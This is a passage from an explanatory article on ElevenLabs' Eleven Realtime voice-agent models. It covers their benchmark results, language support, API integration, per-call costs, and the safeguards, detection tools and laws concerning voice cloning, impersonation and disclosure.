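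Tuning may have made the conversation more pleasant. The default cascade had a preference rating of 937 in September and Max had 998 at launch, which would mean about 59% of people preferred Max. But ratings from different months aren't directly comparable. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting rose from 1046 in September to 1092 in late November, though it is presumably the same model.

### Harder tasks with simulated customers

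Max's advantage over Mini almost disappears in τ-Voice, a test from Sierra in which software plays the customer. Version 1.0, as Artificial Analysis describes it, has 278 scenarios from an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes the customer's lines and ElevenLabs' own Eleven v3 speaks them, in characters that include an impatient woman in her late forties and a softly spoken man from Dhaka who sounds far away. The tested model has tools and a policy document, and it passes only if the company's database ends up in the one correct state.

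Max resolved 47.6% of the scenarios and Mini 46.8%, which places them eighth and ninth of 27 models. Phonic 1.1 leads with 82.8%. These figures probably come from version 1.0, because they didn't change when the leaderboard's chart switched to version 2.0. Artificial Analysis says scores from the two versions are not comparable. Kim doesn't mention τ-Voice in the announcement, perhaps because the results came later.

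Max and Mini differ by about two scenarios here, compared with 27 percentage points in the arena. No source explains this. The two models may share a speech-to-text component. If it gets an account number wrong because the caller has a strong accent, the tool call will fail however well Max reasons. Alternatively, the policies may be too complicated for either language model. For a company considering Max for customer support, the 47.6% is at least as relevant as the 87.1%, because changing a flight under an airline's rules is closer to that work than ordering a pizza.

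Artificial Analysis has since described a test that could help decide between these explanations. In τ-Entity, the model phones a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a phone number or an email address. It gets credit only if it records the detail correctly in three separate calls, one with heavy noise on the line and another with heavy distortion of the customer's speech. The main leaderboard table doesn't include τ-Entity scores yet.

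## Languages, voices, connection and price

Kim says that both Realtime models support more than 90 languages but doesn't list them. The tests of Mini and Max provide little evidence about this claim. Big Bench Audio's thousand puzzles are in English, Full-Duplex-Bench is mostly English, and the one public scenario from the Speech Agent Arena is an English call to a dentist. The simulated customers in τ-Voice speak English with different accents. Nobody has published a test that shows whether Max's 98.8% on spoken reasoning would hold in other languages, such as Polish or Hausa.

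### What a call in Bengali needs

A cascade supports only the languages that all its components share. If a man in Dhaka calls the shop about his parcel and speaks Bengali, speech to text has to transcribe his words correctly. The language model has to interpret them and produce a Bengali answer, probably from instructions and order records in English. Text to speech has to pronounce that answer.

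With ElevenLabs' earlier models, the voice was the main limit on languages. While Eleven v3 was still an early test version, ElevenLabs listed 99 languages for speech to text but only 32 for Flash v2.5, its fast voice model for live agents, and Bengali wasn't one of the 32. *Which languages can I use with ElevenAgents?*, an ElevenLabs help page written before Eleven v4 came out, refers customers to the languages of the voice models. Of the voice models in *Flexible pricing for your needs*, the company's price list, only v4 and v4 Turbo cover more than 90 languages. If Kim's figure is right, Realtime probably uses one of them.

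The closest thing to a language list for Realtime is ElevenLabs' list for the older Eleven v3, which names 74 languages, including Bengali, Hausa, Lingala and Welsh. Eleven v4 presumably still supports them, but the list only helps show which languages Realtime can speak, not which it can understand.

The language model is the least documented part. ElevenLabs doesn't name it, so a customer can't look up how well it understands Welsh. A fluent voice could also make poor answers in Welsh harder to notice.

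### Accuracy by language

The usual measure for speech to text is the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added, and *N* the number the speaker said. If a caller says "Please change my delivery address to fourteen Mill Lane, Leeds" and the transcript has "forty" instead of "fourteen", one of ten words is wrong, so the error rate is only 10% even though the parcel goes to the wrong house.

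ElevenLabs has published accuracy bands for earlier models. Dataconomy's *ElevenLabs launches Scribe* (2025) reports that the first Scribe had an error rate below 5% in more than 25 languages, including English, French, Hindi and Japanese. In the weakest band, error rates ran from 25% to 50%. For Scribe v2, ElevenLabs lists languages such as Belarusian, Catalan and Czech with error rates of 5% or less.

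The difference between the two ends of that scale is large in practice. If errors were independent, a 5% word error rate would put at least one mistake in 40% of ten-word sentences, and a 25% rate would put at least one in 94%. Real errors tend to cluster, and a language model can repair some of them from context, but a caller speaking a language in the weakest band would still have a very poor experience.

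The newer figures are harder to use, partly because ElevenLabs hasn't said that Realtime uses Scribe v3 Live, the model they describe. According to ElevenLabs, that model improves on its predecessor by 44% across 73 languages, so at least 18 of Realtime's languages fall outside the result. The improvement is also relative, so it could mean a drop in error rate from 5% to 2.8% in one language and from 40% to 22.4% in another. The test recordings come from FLEURS, in which people read prepared sentences aloud. Such speech is much easier to transcribe than that of a caller talking without a script on a bad phone line.

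Many bilingual callers also switch language within a sentence, as in "I need to change la dirección de entrega." Scribe v3 Live has a multilingual mode that writes each language in its own script, but ElevenLabs gives no error rate for mixed speech. In November, ElevenLabs fixed a fault that could make its live transcription label the first segment after a switch with the previous language. Live transcription can also report the language before the speaker finishes, but only after it has detected at least four words with confidence in two successive partial transcripts, so a reply like "sí, gracias" is too short.

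### What 17,000 voices guarantee

A voice in ElevenLabs' library is a speaker's identity. According to ElevenLabs' documentation, customers choose the voice separately from the model, and the model determines which languages the voice can speak. Choosing a different voice therefore doesn't add a language. ElevenLabs gives the number of voices as 17,000 on some pages and still as 10,000 on others.

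If the shop chooses a voice recorded by a woman from Glasgow, customers will probably hear a Glaswegian accent in English. Staniszewski and Dabkowski say that in Spanish, an Eleven v4 voice takes on a native speaker's accent while still sounding recognisably like her. They also say it no longer drifts back towards its original accent partway through. They publish no measurements to support either claim.

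"Native" also doesn't specify a regional accent, and a customer in Mexico City may not want an agent who sounds like they're from Madrid. ElevenLabs' language list for its older Multilingual v2 model distinguished Spain from Mexico and Brazil from Portugal, but the v4 announcement gives no such list. A shop that cares about accent should have local people listen to the voice it has chosen, including replies from late in a long conversation.

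Realtime customers can use sliders to adjust their agents' stability, similarity to the original speaker, and clone strength, which controls how closely a professionally cloned voice follows its training recordings. ElevenLabs recommends a clone strength of 0 for most uses. The setting applies only to clones trained for a v4 model, which is another clue that Realtime contains a v4 voice.

### ElevenAgents or the Realtime API

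Besides the phone and WhatsApp connections and the knowledge base, ElevenAgents gives the shop a voice agent for its website and links to contact-centre software. The shop can also write tests that check, for example, whether a forbidden refund promise triggers a guardrail. Once the agent is live, ElevenAgents can alert staff on Slack when tool calls fail more often than usual.

Developers send and receive audio through the Realtime API, along with messages about what is happening in the conversation. ElevenLabs provides a page where they can review these conversations, but they have to build most other features themselves.

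Moving from one route to the other takes some work. ElevenLabs hosts an ElevenAgents agent on its own servers, and a program connects to it by giving the agent's ID, as ElevenLabs' *WebSocket* documentation shows. A Realtime API program connects to a different address and can send the instructions and tools itself.

### A session, step by step

Say the shop puts a "Talk to us" button on its website and uses the Realtime API behind it.

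1. **Authentication.** The shop's server holds a permanent key to its ElevenLabs account. If the web page contained that key, any visitor could copy it and run up a bill. The server instead asks ElevenLabs for a client secret, a temporary password, and passes that to the customer's browser.
2. **Connection.** The browser uses the secret to open a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send data whenever they like.
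3. **Configuration.** The session needs a model, a voice, the shop's instructions and descriptions of its tools. It also has a maximum length, which the developer can set anywhere from one minute to two hours. The default is ten minutes, which a complicated complaint could easily exceed.
4. **Audio.** The browser starts sending the customer's speech. ElevenLabs rejects uncompressed sound at any rate other than 24,000 samples a second. ElevenLabs sends messages when the customer starts and stops speaking, followed by the reply in pieces.
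5. **Tool calls.** These requests and their results travel over the same connection, and the shop's own software has to carry out each lookup.
6. **Closure.** Either side can end the session. ElevenLabs also closes audio sessions that have been idle for three minutes. Until early November it allowed only one minute, which is not long for somebody hunting for a receipt.

### Switching from OpenAI

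ElevenLabs deliberately copied this interface from OpenAI's Realtime API. Kim says that developers can switch a working OpenAI program over by changing only the address and the model name, and that OpenAI's software library works unmodified.

Changing the address is not quite enough. The program also needs ElevenLabs credentials, and Kim's sample code selects an ElevenLabs voice. In its launch notes, ElevenLabs tells developers to change the session configuration as well. Kim refers them to a migration guide for the remaining differences. The biggest is that the interface works only over WebSocket.

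The audio formats differ a little. ElevenLabs and OpenAI both require 24,000 samples a second for uncompressed sound, so that rule shouldn't break anything. But ElevenLabs no longer lists A-law, a compressed format that many phone networks use, so a program that relies on it has to convert the sound first.

Smaller gaps have appeared since launch. Until ElevenLabs fixed the problem in November, a late tool result could block the agent's next reply. ElevenLabs also had to add token counts to the message that ends each reply so that developers could calculate what a conversation costs. A team that switches should therefore rerun its tests, even if its program connects on the first attempt.

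Compatible code doesn't guarantee an equivalent conversation. If Eleven Realtime's language model receives only a transcript, a pronunciation tutor moved from one of OpenAI's fused models could run without an error and still give much worse lessons.

The compatibility is also limited to OpenAI's Realtime API. OpenAI's newer GPT-Live models use a different address and opening message, so a developer who has already moved to them would have more to rewrite.

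### WebSocket and WebRTC

WebSocket delivers all data in order, which is ideal for text but awkward for live speech. If a customer on a train loses one 20-millisecond piece of sound and resending it takes 200 milliseconds, about ten later pieces have to wait behind it, even though they arrived intact. That stall is noticeable with a model that normally replies in 0.57 seconds.

WebRTC is the technology browsers use for video calls. It usually skips a missing piece of sound and covers the gap, so the listener hears a slightly rough syllable instead of a pause. OpenAI's *Realtime API with WebSocket* recommends WebRTC for browsers and mobile apps because it is more robust. WebSocket works well between two servers with a good connection.

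Journal du Net reported that the Realtime API didn't support WebRTC at launch, and that still seems to be true. Kim's post, last updated on 29 October, says the API supports only WebSocket. ElevenLabs' release notes to late November include many changes to the Realtime API, but not the addition of WebRTC.

Developers can get around the restriction in two ways. They can use ElevenAgents, which supports WebRTC, and ElevenLabs' software kit for Apple devices uses WebRTC for voice conversations. This presumably works for agents that use a Realtime model. Or they can connect the app to their own server by WebRTC and have the server pass the sound to ElevenLabs by WebSocket, which adds a network hop.

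### What a five-minute call costs

Through the Realtime API, both models cost $0.08 per minute of connected audio, plus a charge for tokens, the fragments of text that a language model takes in and writes. Mini costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Max costs $1.80 and $9. Journal du Net couldn't give token prices in October because ElevenLabs hadn't published them yet.

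ElevenLabs estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. A five-minute call at 150 words a minute contains 750 words, or 1,000 tokens. Suppose the caller and the agent each say half the words over ten equal exchanges, and the shop's instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens. For every reply, the language model processes the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. Its input grows from 2,050 tokens for the first reply to 2,950 for the tenth, for a total of 25,000 over the call.

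| Part of the call | Mini | Max |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes of connected audio | $0.400 | $0.400 |
| 25,000 input tokens | $0.005 | $0.045 |
| 500 output tokens | $0.003 | $0.005 |
| Total | $0.408 | $0.450 |

This leaves out tool calls, which make the language model run again, and any tokens Max uses for reasoning. ElevenLabs' own estimates of typical use should cover more of these costs, so they are better for budgeting. By those estimates, its $990 monthly plan includes about 11,794 minutes of Mini or 9,714 minutes of Max, or 8.4 and 10.2 cents a minute. A five-minute call therefore costs about $0.42 with Mini and $0.51 with Max.

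Mini is therefore only about 18% cheaper, even though its input tokens cost a ninth as much, because the audio charge is nearly the whole bill. It may not be cheaper once failures are counted. If every call lasted five minutes and the models completed tasks as often as they did in the Speech Agent Arena, each completed task would cost $0.70 with Mini and $0.59 with Max. At the τ-Voice success rates, which are almost equal for the two models, it would cost $0.90 with Mini and $1.07 with Max. Customers may want to check which model they are using, because the ElevenAgents dashboard selects Max when they switch an agent to Realtime, while the Realtime API defaults to Mini.

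Each plan limits simultaneous calls, from 4 on the free plan to 40 on the $990 plan. ElevenLabs charges $0.16 a minute for audio above the limit, so busy periods cost more. The free plan includes roughly 14 minutes of Mini or 12 of Max.

According to Journal du Net, Realtime models in ElevenAgents follow the standard price per minute, and the menu shows an estimate for each model. ElevenLabs cut that price on its Starter plan from $0.10 to $0.08. According to ElevenLabs' *For Developers*, a session's cost depends on its length and tokens. The same call should therefore cost about the same by either route if the token rates are the same.

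Customers can't calculate the cost of extras from ElevenLabs' public price list, which omits the amounts and doesn't show whether the charges apply to Realtime agents. ElevenLabs' billing records for agents have categories for v4 voices and knowledge base searches, and some library voices carry a surcharge that rewards the voice actor. A phone company may also charge for the line.

A developer could buy similar parts separately for much less. Scribe v3 Live costs $0.22 an hour, and v4 Turbo costs about 4 cents per minute of speech. If the agent talks half the time, the two cost about 2.4 cents per minute of conversation, compared with 8 cents for Realtime's audio. The extra 5.6 cents pays for turn-taking and for running the whole chain, which the developer would otherwise have to build.

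At 8.4 cents a minute, Mini also isn't cheap next to its rivals, although Kim presents it as the low-cost option. LiveKit, which sells access to many companies' models, estimates 6.8 cents a minute for OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1, 2.2 cents for its mini version, and 1.8 cents for Google's Gemini 3.8 Live. Grok Voice 3.0 costs 8 cents. Mini is more than four times the price of Gemini. These estimates depend on LiveKit's assumptions about how much each side talks, but no plausible change in the assumptions would close that gap.

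## Impersonation, consent and disclosure

Synthetic speech can deceive people in a recording or a conversation. A tool like Chimera could make a clip of a real person saying things they never said. Thousands might watch the clip, but they can replay it, compare it with other footage and run detection software on it. A voice agent could phone someone who mistakes it for a human or, if it uses a cloned voice, for their daughter. The call reaches only one person, who has to decide what to do during the call.

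People aren't good at telling cloned voices from real ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs' software to clone the voices of 220 people and played the results to listeners. When listeners compared a clone with the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a generated voice as generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The clones came from models older than Eleven v4. People might do better with a relative's voice than these listeners did with strangers' voices, but unlike the listeners, they wouldn't be expecting a test when they answered the phone.

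ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company's overview of its safeguards, names neither Chimera nor Realtime. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated on 9 October 2026, applies to audio, images and video from any of its services, including products that other companies build on them. The policy almost certainly binds users of all three new models, and even an unsuccessful attempt to break it counts as a violation. Software might not enforce the policy, however, and enforcement can differ from one model to the next.

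### Permission to use a voice or a face

Eleven v4 can clone a voice from 10 seconds of audio, according to Infobae's *La IA solo necesita 10 segundos de audio para clonar la voz* (2026). Many people have posted that much of their own speech online.

ElevenLabs' strongest consent check covers Professional Voice Cloning, which makes a closer copy from longer recordings. In 2025, ElevenLabs said its voiceCAPTCHA verification ensured that users of this tool could clone only their own voice. The user reads a text aloud, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. A strict threshold for a match will reject some honest users who have a cold, but loosening it may let the software accept a sibling.

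ElevenLabs describes no such check for quick clones from a short sample. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs was one of the four because it only required users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. This gives the company grounds to ban users who lie, but doesn't prevent them from cloning a voice without permission. ElevenLabs may have tightened the requirement since.

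With Realtime, the consent check happens when the voice is cloned, long before the call. The agent has only the permission that the speaker gave for the clone, which may be narrower than the business assumes. For example, an actor who agreed to the use of a cloned voice for audiobooks may not have agreed to its use in debt collection calls.

Chimera raises the question of consent for faces as well as voices. ElevenLabs' *Image & Video Terms*, dated 11 June 2026, forbid users to generate the likeness of anyone under 18 and require them to follow the rules of the outside companies whose models they use. The terms don't describe any check that adults in uploaded photographs have consented to appear. They predate Chimera but probably cover it, since they apply to video tools that run partly on other companies' models. They also allow those companies to process what users upload, so if Chimera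 accepts photographs, ByteDance may receive pictures of people's faces.

ByteDance may impose its own check. Venice's *Seedance face consent* explains that Venice, another platform, must obtain consent before Seedance 2.0 will use an image or video containing a human face, and that the system rejects recognisable public figures. ComfyUI, a tool for building image and video workflows, offers a verification step for real people and then issues an ID so the same person can appear again. Both examples concern the previous Seedance model on other platforms, so they show only that such checks are possible. Venice's consent step also doesn't run when the user supplies only text, and a written description can be enough to suggest a famous face.

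### The Biden call and the blocked voices

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the upcoming presidential primary. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that Pindrop, a voice security company, cleaned up a recording of the call, and that ElevenLabs' detector rated the result an 84% match with its technology. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible.

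ElevenLabs then introduced "no-go voices", a block on cloning especially risky voices, starting with those of political candidates. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* describes the block and the company's rules against impersonating candidates. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that its journalists were at first still able to get a clone of Biden's voice and make it say anything. ElevenLabs says it now blocks celebrities and other high-risk voices, but it has published no figures on how many attempts get through.

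The permitted way to use a famous voice is to license it. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* describes a marketplace where brands can deal with the rights holders for figures such as Mark Twain and Amelia Earhart. (Twain's must be a reconstruction, since no recording of his voice is known to survive.)

A list of blocked voices protects only the people on it. It would not stop a scammer from imitating a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for bail money, because nobody has put the grandson on the list.

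The block probably applies to voices that users clone for Eleven v4 and then use in Chimera or a Realtime agent. But if Chimera lets users send a recording straight to Seedance, the voice would bypass ElevenLabs' cloning tool, so ElevenLabs would need another check for those recordings.

Blocking words is harder in a conversation than in a script. ElevenLabs says it monitors its platform with AI classifiers and human reviewers, who could in principle stop a Chimera script before anyone sees the video. Realtime's language model writes its lines during the call, so there is no script to check beforehand. A fraudulent agent's individual sentences may also be harmless, since "Could you read me the code we just sent you?" is an ordinary question from a real bank.

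### Tracing a clip to an account

ElevenLabs said in 2025 that it could trace generated content to the account that made it. In the Biden case, it banned the account within a week of the call.

The same case shows that tracing an account may not identify everyone responsible. A New Orleans magician made the recording, but a political consultant, Steve Kramer, paid for it and arranged the calls. ElevenLabs' records could lead to the magician, but the company had no reason to have Kramer's name. An account can also be stolen or opened with false details.

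Tracing misuse to a person is more complicated for Realtime because the account usually belongs to a business or developer, whose users may be responsible. If an app lets anyone set up a talking character through the Realtime API, ElevenLabs can identify the app but may need the app's records to identify the user. Some ElevenAgents customers can turn on Zero Retention Mode, which stops ElevenLabs from keeping certain data. This helps protect the privacy of patients discussing their health, but it could leave fewer records for tracing misuse. For Chimera, ElevenLabs might need ByteDance's records as well as its own.

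### Provenance records and watermarks

ElevenLabs supports C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from. The software that makes a clip computes a fingerprint of it, a value that changes if anyone alters the file. The software puts this fingerprint in a short record with a statement such as "generated with AI" and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the fingerprint to see whether it still matches the one in the record.

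Such a record is very good evidence when it is present, but a screen recording is a new file without the record, and many websites strip such data when they compress an upload. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a clip is real. The method suits Chimera much better than Realtime, because a finished video is a file that can carry a record, while a person answering the phone receives only sound. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether Chimera's clips carry one.

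A watermark hides the signal in the picture or sound itself, so it is more likely to survive copying. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 videos made in CapCut carry an invisible mark, but Chimera is a different model in a different product. Even if Chimera's pictures carry ByteDance's mark, its soundtrack might not, because ElevenLabs may replace the sound that Seedance generates. ElevenLabs doesn't document a watermark for Realtime's speech either, though in principle one could survive a phone line.

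### Detection after publication

ElevenLabs' free detector, the AI Speech Classifier, estimates the probability that its software made a recording. ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier*, a guide to the tool, gives 99% precision and 80% recall for files that nobody has modified. These measures are:

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of ElevenLabs recordings the detector correctly flags, *FN* the number it misses, and *FP* the number of other recordings it wrongly flags. At 80% recall, the detector misses 200 of every 1,000 ElevenLabs recordings.

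The detector's precision could be well below 99% in practice, because precision depends on what share of the recordings come from ElevenLabs, and ElevenLabs doesn't disclose that share for its test. If the test had 1,000 ElevenLabs recordings and 1,000 others, the detector would have caught 800 and wrongly flagged about 8 of the others, a false alarm rate of 0.8%. If a newsroom checked 10,000 clips and ElevenLabs had made only 100 of them, the detector would, at the same rates, catch 80 and wrongly flag about 80 of the other 9,900. Its precision would then be about 50%.

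When ElevenLabs released its detector in 2023, Biometric Update's *Generative speech firm ElevenLabs raises $19M, launches tool to snuff out deepfakes* reported the company's claim of up to 99% accuracy on unmodified files and 90% on files with compression or added echo. Phone lines compress speech, so a recorded Realtime call belongs in the second group. The 84% for the Biden call was the detector's score for a single recording that Pindrop had already cleaned up, so it doesn't measure how often the detector is right.

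A detector built for older models can also miss the output of new ones. In August 2025, ElevenLabs warned on its *AI Speech Classifier* web page that the tool did not reliably classify speech from Eleven v3. By November 2026 ElevenLabs had removed the warning, but it doesn't list the models the detector covers. The 99% and 80% figures were already in the guide in June, before Eleven v4 existed, so they can't apply to speech from v4. There are no separate figures for Chimera or Realtime.

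ElevenLabs' detector uses only the first minute of a recording. In a recorded call, the human may do most of the talking in that minute. A Chimera clip could have music over the speech, or a voice that Seedance made, which the detector may not recognise. ElevenLabs' *In focus*, from 2024, concedes that classifiers are not a complete solution and also supports signed records.

Some platforms search for a specific person's likeness rather than signs of AI. YouTube lets eligible creators submit a government ID and a video of their face, then looks for their likeness in other people's uploads. This would work on a Chimera clip with or without a watermark, but only for people who have enrolled and only after someone posts the clip on YouTube.

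### Telling callers what they are talking to

ElevenLabs' *Disclosure requirements* oblige ElevenAgents customers to tell people, immediately before any interaction, that the customer is using AI, is recording the conversation, and may share it with ElevenLabs and the companies behind the language models. On a phone call the agent can give this notice itself, and ElevenLabs' suggested wording opens with "Hi, I'm an AI assistant." The requirement applies to the platform, so it covers Realtime agents in ElevenAgents. ElevenLabs doesn't mention the separate Realtime API there, so it's unclear whether developers who use the API must give the same notice.

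The company's general advice has become less direct. ElevenLabs' *Safety framework for AI voice agents*, from 2025, said that users should always be told at the start that they are speaking with an AI. Its sample greeting was weaker than this principle. The agent introduced itself by name as a "virtual support agent", which some callers might take to mean a person working from home. The current version, *Our layered safety framework for AI agents*, doesn't repeat the principle, and tells businesses to define in the agent's instructions how it presents itself. The contractual duty remains, so this may be only a change of emphasis.

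Callers can also miss the notice if a noise cuts off the greeting, so the shop should turn interruptions off until the notice is over. It should check that the notice is in a language the caller understands.

None of this helps against someone who wants to deceive, because a scammer who calls a grandmother using a clone of her grandson's voice won't disclose it. Her best defence is to hang up and ring her grandson on the number she already has, which works however good the clone is.

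### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act covers clips and calls. A company that provides a conversational system must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious from the context. Companies that provide generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, meaning a clip that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, must disclose that it is artificial. For art, satire and fiction, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. People must get the information no later than their first contact with the system or the clip.

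These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market before that date until 2 February 2027 to add the machine-readable marking. A provisional deal between the Parliament and the Council in May 2026 brought that deadline forward to 2 December 2026. ElevenLabs released Eleven v4, Chimera and Realtime after 2 August, so the extra time shouldn't cover them. Seedance 2.5 came out on 31 July, two days before the cut-off.

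The marking duty applies to Realtime's speech because it is synthetic audio, but the duty is hard to meet on a phone call, which can't carry a signed record. A watermark in the sound seems the natural solution. It is also debatable whether ElevenLabs or the shop is the provider when a shop builds an agent on ElevenLabs' platform and gives it the shop's name. A shop with European customers would be unwise to leave the notice to ElevenLabs.

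In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans* notes that the ruling gave regulators and state attorneys general a direct way to take action. The commission later fined Kramer $6 million under separate rules against falsified caller ID.

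A business therefore generally needs a person's consent before a Realtime agent phones them, and usually written consent if it is selling something. The agent must identify the business at the start of the call. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, so 10,000 unlawful calls could cost a business $5 million even if the violations weren't deliberate. But the ruling doesn't require the agent to say that it is an AI, and the law covers only calls that a business makes. When the woman with the missing parcel rings an American shop, ElevenLabs' contract requires more disclosure than the federal robocall rules do.

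In the United States, protection against impersonation in clips depends mostly on state law. Mondaq's *Is This Real?*, a legal overview from September 2026, explains that the right of publicity often gives people the most direct claim when somebody uses their voice or face commercially without permission, and that more states are adding civil and criminal liability for AI replicas. A company that puts a lookalike of a real actor in a Chimera advertisement could face such a claim. ElevenLabs would be unlikely to pay, because its Image & Video terms exclude its usual cover for intellectual property claims.
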